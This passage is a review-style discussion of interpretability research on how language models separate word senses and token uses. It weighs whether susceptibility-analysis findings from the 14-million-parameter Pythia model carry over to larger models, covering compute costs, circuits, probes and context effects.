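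The experiment that swapped vectors between contexts in GPT-2, Llama and Qwen measured how the ten most likely next tokens changed. For words with unrelated meanings, between 23 and 34 per cent of these tokens matched the context the vector came from after a swap in the early layers, and about 95 per cent did after a swap in the late layers. However, the vector after the last layer determines the prediction at that position, so swapping it guarantees a perfect match for any two contexts, even when the word has the same sense in both. The middle layers are more informative, with matches of about 78 per cent in GPT-2 and 68 per cent in Qwen.

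Removing neurons gives more specific evidence, because it can show whether the model uses a distinction between senses and not just any difference between contexts. Ait Hou and Hwa found that GPT-2 favoured words that fit the right sense, such as "loan" for one sense of "bank" and "river" for the other, 73 per cent of the time. Removing the neurons that distinguished the senses lowered this by 8 percentage points, while removing the same number of neurons that did not distinguish them lowered it by less than one point. So GPT-2 uses at least part of the separation in its activations, but it kept most of its accuracy without those neurons.

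## Which findings from small models can be carried over to large ones?

Some of the evidence in earlier sections comes from large models, including the influence functions at 52 billion parameters and the blending of senses in activations at 70 billion. But the detailed map of token uses comes from a 14-million-parameter model, so applying it to a much larger model is an extrapolation.

Saying that a finding carries over to a large model can mean that the method still runs, that the large model contains the same structure, or that the same conclusion holds. One of these can be true without another. A method can run on a large model without finding anything recognisable, and a large model can have all of a small model's groupings but behave differently because it also has others.

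### Does the method still run?

Baker and colleagues estimate the cost of computing susceptibilities for one checkpoint as

m C (T + kF).

Here m is the number of components, C is the number of draws (about 100), and k is the number of datasets whose losses the researcher needs at each draw. T is the compute needed for a training step, and F is the compute needed for a forward pass, which runs text through the model without changing it.

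A training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes. Each draw requires one training step and a forward pass on each of 13 datasets, or about 16 forward passes in total. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 384 heads, so at 100 draws per head, each model needs about 384 × 100 × 16 = 614,400 forward passes. A forward pass through the larger model takes about four times as much computation, so the larger model should cost about four times as much to run. Baker and colleagues report costs of around $2,000 and $5,000, a ratio of only 2.5. Larger models often use the hardware more efficiently, which might explain the gap.

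The cost rises faster when the number of heads also grows. Pythia-12B has 1,440 heads, and a forward pass takes about nine times as much computation as in Pythia-1.4B. The formula therefore gives a cost about 35 times higher, or roughly $175,000 per checkpoint. If the cost of a pass kept growing as slowly as it did between 410M and 1.4B, the figure would be closer to $80,000. A large laboratory could afford either, which fits Baker and colleagues' claim that there is no theoretical or practical barrier to reaching 10 billion parameters.

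These estimates could be far too low, because the formula counts one training step per draw. For the clusters in the two largest Pythia models, Gordon and colleagues took 160 steps between draws. At that rate, a draw requires 493F instead of 16F, about 31 times as much. Baker and colleagues don't say which sampling settings their dollar figures cover.

Following a token's uses through training would also require analyzing many checkpoints. Baker and colleagues say that, in total, this typically takes about as much compute as training the model. They have preliminary evidence that a small subset of the heads could give most of the signal. Studying only those heads would help with broad patterns, but the heads left out might be the ones that separate two uses of a rare word.

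The reward model that Wang and colleagues studied in September 2026 has 9 billion parameters, close to the size in the claim. Computing its susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 processors. The same draws could serve all of the benchmark losses, but a vector with one entry per attention head needs separate draws for every head. Repeating the whole procedure for 1,024 heads, as in Pythia-6.9B, would take about 2 million processor-hours. A study of token senses should take less time, because it could use much less text than the 74,508 pairs of answers in the reward-model study. Still, the 9-billion-parameter result doesn't show that computing head-by-head vectors is practical at this size.

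Wang and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining a 9-billion-parameter model on reweighted data, and the results show that the estimates contain usable information at that size. As an unwanted side effect, the new weights lowered accuracy on the easiest comparisons by 44.1 percentage points for questions that a chatbot should answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal. When they restored the normal weights of those pairs and retrained the model, the drop shrank to 13.3 points.

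These estimates can be useful but still inaccurate. Wang and colleagues point out that SGLD with a constant step size has a bias that doesn't vanish, and that the usual guarantees probably don't apply to neural networks. They also set nβ to 300, compared with 3 or 10 for the Pythia clusters. The method has been run on a model with 9 billion parameters, but with different observables and settings, and on whole answers instead of tokens.

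### Does a large model contain the same structure?

The clusters from Pythia-14M keep a low conductance in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, though token identity could explain part of that result. The links between clusters are another kind of evidence. Gordon and colleagues connect two clusters if tokens from one often appear in the contexts of the other. In HTML, for example, they found a chain of clusters that follows the order of the code: the opening `<`, the tag's name, attributes such as `class`, the sign `="`, and finally the closing tag.

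According to Gordon and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues (2023) noted a very similar network among the sparse features of a one-layer transformer. The two studies used different models and methods, so the network probably reflects the structure of HTML rather than a quirk of Pythia-14M. But the second model is also small, and HTML has much stricter rules than ordinary English. The similarity is therefore weak evidence about whether a large model would keep a small model's grouping of "bank" or "match".

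Research on circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out a task, covers a wider range of sizes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters kept the same overall algorithm for tasks such as working out which of two people receives something, even as individual components changed roles over time. This suggests that a distinction between token senses found in a small model is worth looking for in a large one, though it may not be in the corresponding heads.

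*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also shows why matching connections is a poor test. It repeatedly extracted circuits for a copying task and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. Even within the same model and token frequency range, the overlap averaged only 0.79 in Pythia-70M and 0.38 in Pythia-1.4B. Yet the circuits appeared to do the same computation. For instance, connections that the search had found only for rare tokens helped with common tokens almost as much.

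Gordon and colleagues suggest that the two uses of the opening bracket involve different computational mechanisms because their susceptibility vectors fall in different clusters. The circuits are a reason to be cautious about this inference, since a visible difference in structure need not mean a different computation. They don't refute it, because the study used another method and didn't examine token senses. The same procedure also detected a real difference in small networks that had learned two distinct rules, so it can find separate mechanisms.

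Researchers can also compare whole feature spaces, meaning the arrangement of all the sparse features in a model. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does this, and comes from the group whose Pythia-70M features Gordon and colleagues matched to their clusters. High similarity between two spaces would be encouraging, but it could easily hide a difference in how the models represent one word. One hundred features form 4,950 pairs. If a large model put the two senses of "bank" far apart, a small model put them together, and all the other distances agreed, only one pair would differ, and a similarity score for the whole space would barely change.

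### Interference that transfers to much larger models

The widest gap in size between a source model and a target model is in *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which studies polysemanticity. The term sounds like polysemy but describes a property of networks, in which a single neuron or other unit responds to several unrelated things. One consequence is interference, where activity related to one concept disturbs the processing of another.

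Gong and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small that interfered with each other despite having unrelated meanings. They intervened on prompts, tokens, features and neurons, and measured how the next-token probabilities changed. They then used interference patterns shared by both small models to design interventions for three larger instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1. They report that these interventions reliably shifted the larger models' behaviour in predictable ways, without access to those models' internals.

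The largest of these models has 1,000 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M and comes from another family, which makes this result stronger evidence of transfer than anything in the susceptibility literature. But Gong and colleagues influenced the large models from outside, so the result shows similar effects on outputs without showing whether the features are arranged similarly inside. The models also learned from overlapping kinds of text. Two concepts that look unrelated to a person may be indirectly linked in that text, and each model could have learned the link separately.

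Either explanation would help predict which token senses a large model confuses. If river contexts made both small models slightly more likely to continue "bank" with a word about lending, a larger model might do the same. Agreement between the two small models matters because it filters out quirks of a single network. The list of 510 clusters from Pythia-14M has not been filtered this way.

### When size changes the result

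A conclusion about a small model may not hold for a large one, even if the large model has all the structure of the small one. Three studies from 2026 give examples.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested whether activation vectors separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They used a very simple classifier called a mass-mean probe. If μ₁ is the average vector for grammatical sentences and μ₀ the average for ungrammatical ones, the probe computes

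θ = μ₁ − μ₀

and calls a new sentence grammatical if its vector x has a positive product θ·x. Before fitting the probe, Li and Kim subtracted the average vector for each token from all its occurrences, so the probe couldn't rely on which token it was looking at.

A probe fitted to example sentences from linguistics was tested on 67 datasets, each about one grammatical pattern. It counted as successful on a dataset if it beat a probe fitted to shuffled labels by at least 5 percentage points. It succeeded on nine of the datasets (13.4 per cent) in Pythia-14M and on 63 (94.0 per cent) in Qwen3-14B. These two models come from different families, so they differ in more than size, but across all 25 models size was the best predictor of success.

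Pythia-14M isn't ignorant of grammar. Like all the other models, it gives the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability more often than chance would. Li and Kim also used the probe to choose between the two sentences of each pair, and compared its accuracy with that of the model's own probabilities. The probe did much worse in small models, by up to 13.4 percentage points, but it caught up as size increased and was up to 6.9 points better in some larger models. So in a small model, a distinction can affect the predictions without showing up clearly in the vectors that the probe examines. (Li and Kim looked only at the last layer, and another layer might have done better.)

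The same probe would work for "bank", with μ₁ and μ₀ as the average vectors for its two senses. If senses behave like grammar, we could infer almost nothing about a model with 14 billion parameters from a failure in Pythia-14M, and not much about Pythia-14M itself. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the failure to find dictionary senses among the susceptibility clusters extends to larger models. A success in a small model seems safer to generalize to larger ones, since success generally became more common with size.

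### Two effects of context that scale in opposite directions

A token's sense depends on its context. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) found in *Better and Worse with Scale* that whether larger models use context better depends on the kind of context. They gave models factual prompts such as "The capital of Germany is", preceded by either a counterfactual or a random context. A counterfactual context made a false claim, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich." A random context was a single unrelated word, such as "Calculator."

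They measured how much the added text raised the model's score for the misleading token d:

Δ = score(d with the context) − score(d without it).

An increase of 1 in a token's score multiplies its odds by about 2.7 against any token whose score stays the same. The next table gives the results for the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models. The last column is the exponent b in the fitted curve Δ = aN^b, where N is the number of parameters, so a negative b means the effect shrinks as models get larger.

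| Context | Δ at 111 million | Δ at 13 billion | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.33 |
| Random | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.22 |

True statements on a related subject also had less effect in larger models, and true but irrelevant statements had more. Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters showed the same four trends, but all were somewhat weaker. The trends may be stronger in Cerebras-GPT partly because its larger models also trained on more text, while the Pythia models all trained on the same amount.

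Even the order of the two effects might not carry over to larger models. In every Cerebras-GPT model, a false claim misled the model more than a random word did, but the gap was small at 13 billion parameters, the largest size tested. If both curves continued, they would cross at about 17 billion. A researcher who studied only the small models would have been confident in a ranking that might reverse in larger ones.

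Kukreja and colleagues interpret the results as two tendencies that grow with model size: copying tokens from the context, and filtering out content that conflicts with what the model knows. They measured only output scores, so this is a hypothesis about the mechanism. If it is right, the effect of size on token senses is hard to predict. Stronger copying in a larger model could make the susceptibility vectors for the two senses of "the Avon bank" more alike, while greater attention to meaning could make them less alike. The net effect might differ between a word's first appearance in a text and its later repetitions, so a comparison across sizes should separate the two.

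### The smallest models as special cases

In the third study, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Pythia-70M's accuracy at copying tokens rose from 30 per cent for the rarest group to 67 per cent for the most common, while the larger models were nearly perfect on every group. The circuits for rare tokens were bigger than those for common tokens in the larger models, but smaller in Pythia-70M. The study calls Pythia-70M a "boundary case" and qualifies its conclusions accordingly.

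Token frequency matters for senses because one would expect larger models to improve on rare words and on rare uses of common words. A small model that can't reliably copy a rare token may predict it in some other way, and the token's susceptibility vector could then reflect how hard the token is to predict more than how it is used. In a larger model that difficulty would disappear and the vector might change, even if neither model represented the token's sense.

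The detailed susceptibility map comes from Pythia-14M, which has a fifth as many parameters as Pythia-70M. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* didn't test Pythia-14M, and it studied copying, which isn't the same as separating senses. But Li and Kim's results point the same way, with nine successful datasets for Pythia-14M and at least 27 for every other model. Pythia-14M was an outlier in that study, not just the low end of a smooth trend. Pythia-160M or Pythia-410M would be a safer starting point for findings meant to extend to large models, although both need more compute and yield fewer clusters.

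### One family, one corpus and no frontier models

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters come from one family of models trained on one collection of text. For functional uses, the training text may matter as much as model size. Most of the clearest splits between uses of brackets, dollar signs and asterisks come from scientific papers and mathematics exercises in the Pile. A model trained mainly on novels and news would be less likely to learn these distinctions. A tokenizer that divided the text differently could also remove some of them or create new ones.

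The Pythia models are also base models, trained only to continue text, while most people use models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots often use asterisks for bold type and lists, and the people or programs that rate their answers may reward such formatting. The further training could therefore sharpen the difference between an asterisk for emphasis and one for multiplication, or it could leave the difference unchanged. The interference study included instruction-tuned models, but nobody appears to have compared susceptibility vectors for the same token before and after such training.

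Gordon and colleagues note that susceptibility analysis has not been demonstrated on frontier models, the most capable of the day. The 9-billion-parameter reward model is not one of them.

Baker and colleagues respond to the objection about size by presenting their small-model work as a validation that simple analysis reveals simple patterns in simple models. They agree that it is an open question whether more complex analysis will reveal complex structure in larger ones, and they expect that principal component analysis, which worked well on their 3-million-parameter model, won't be enough by itself. This is a fair defence of starting small, because a method that failed to find a known copying circuit in a two-layer network would hardly justify spending $5,000 to test it on a bigger one. The defence supports carrying over the method, but it gives no reason to expect that the distinctions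 found in Pythia-14M, or missing from it, will be the same in a model a thousand times its size.
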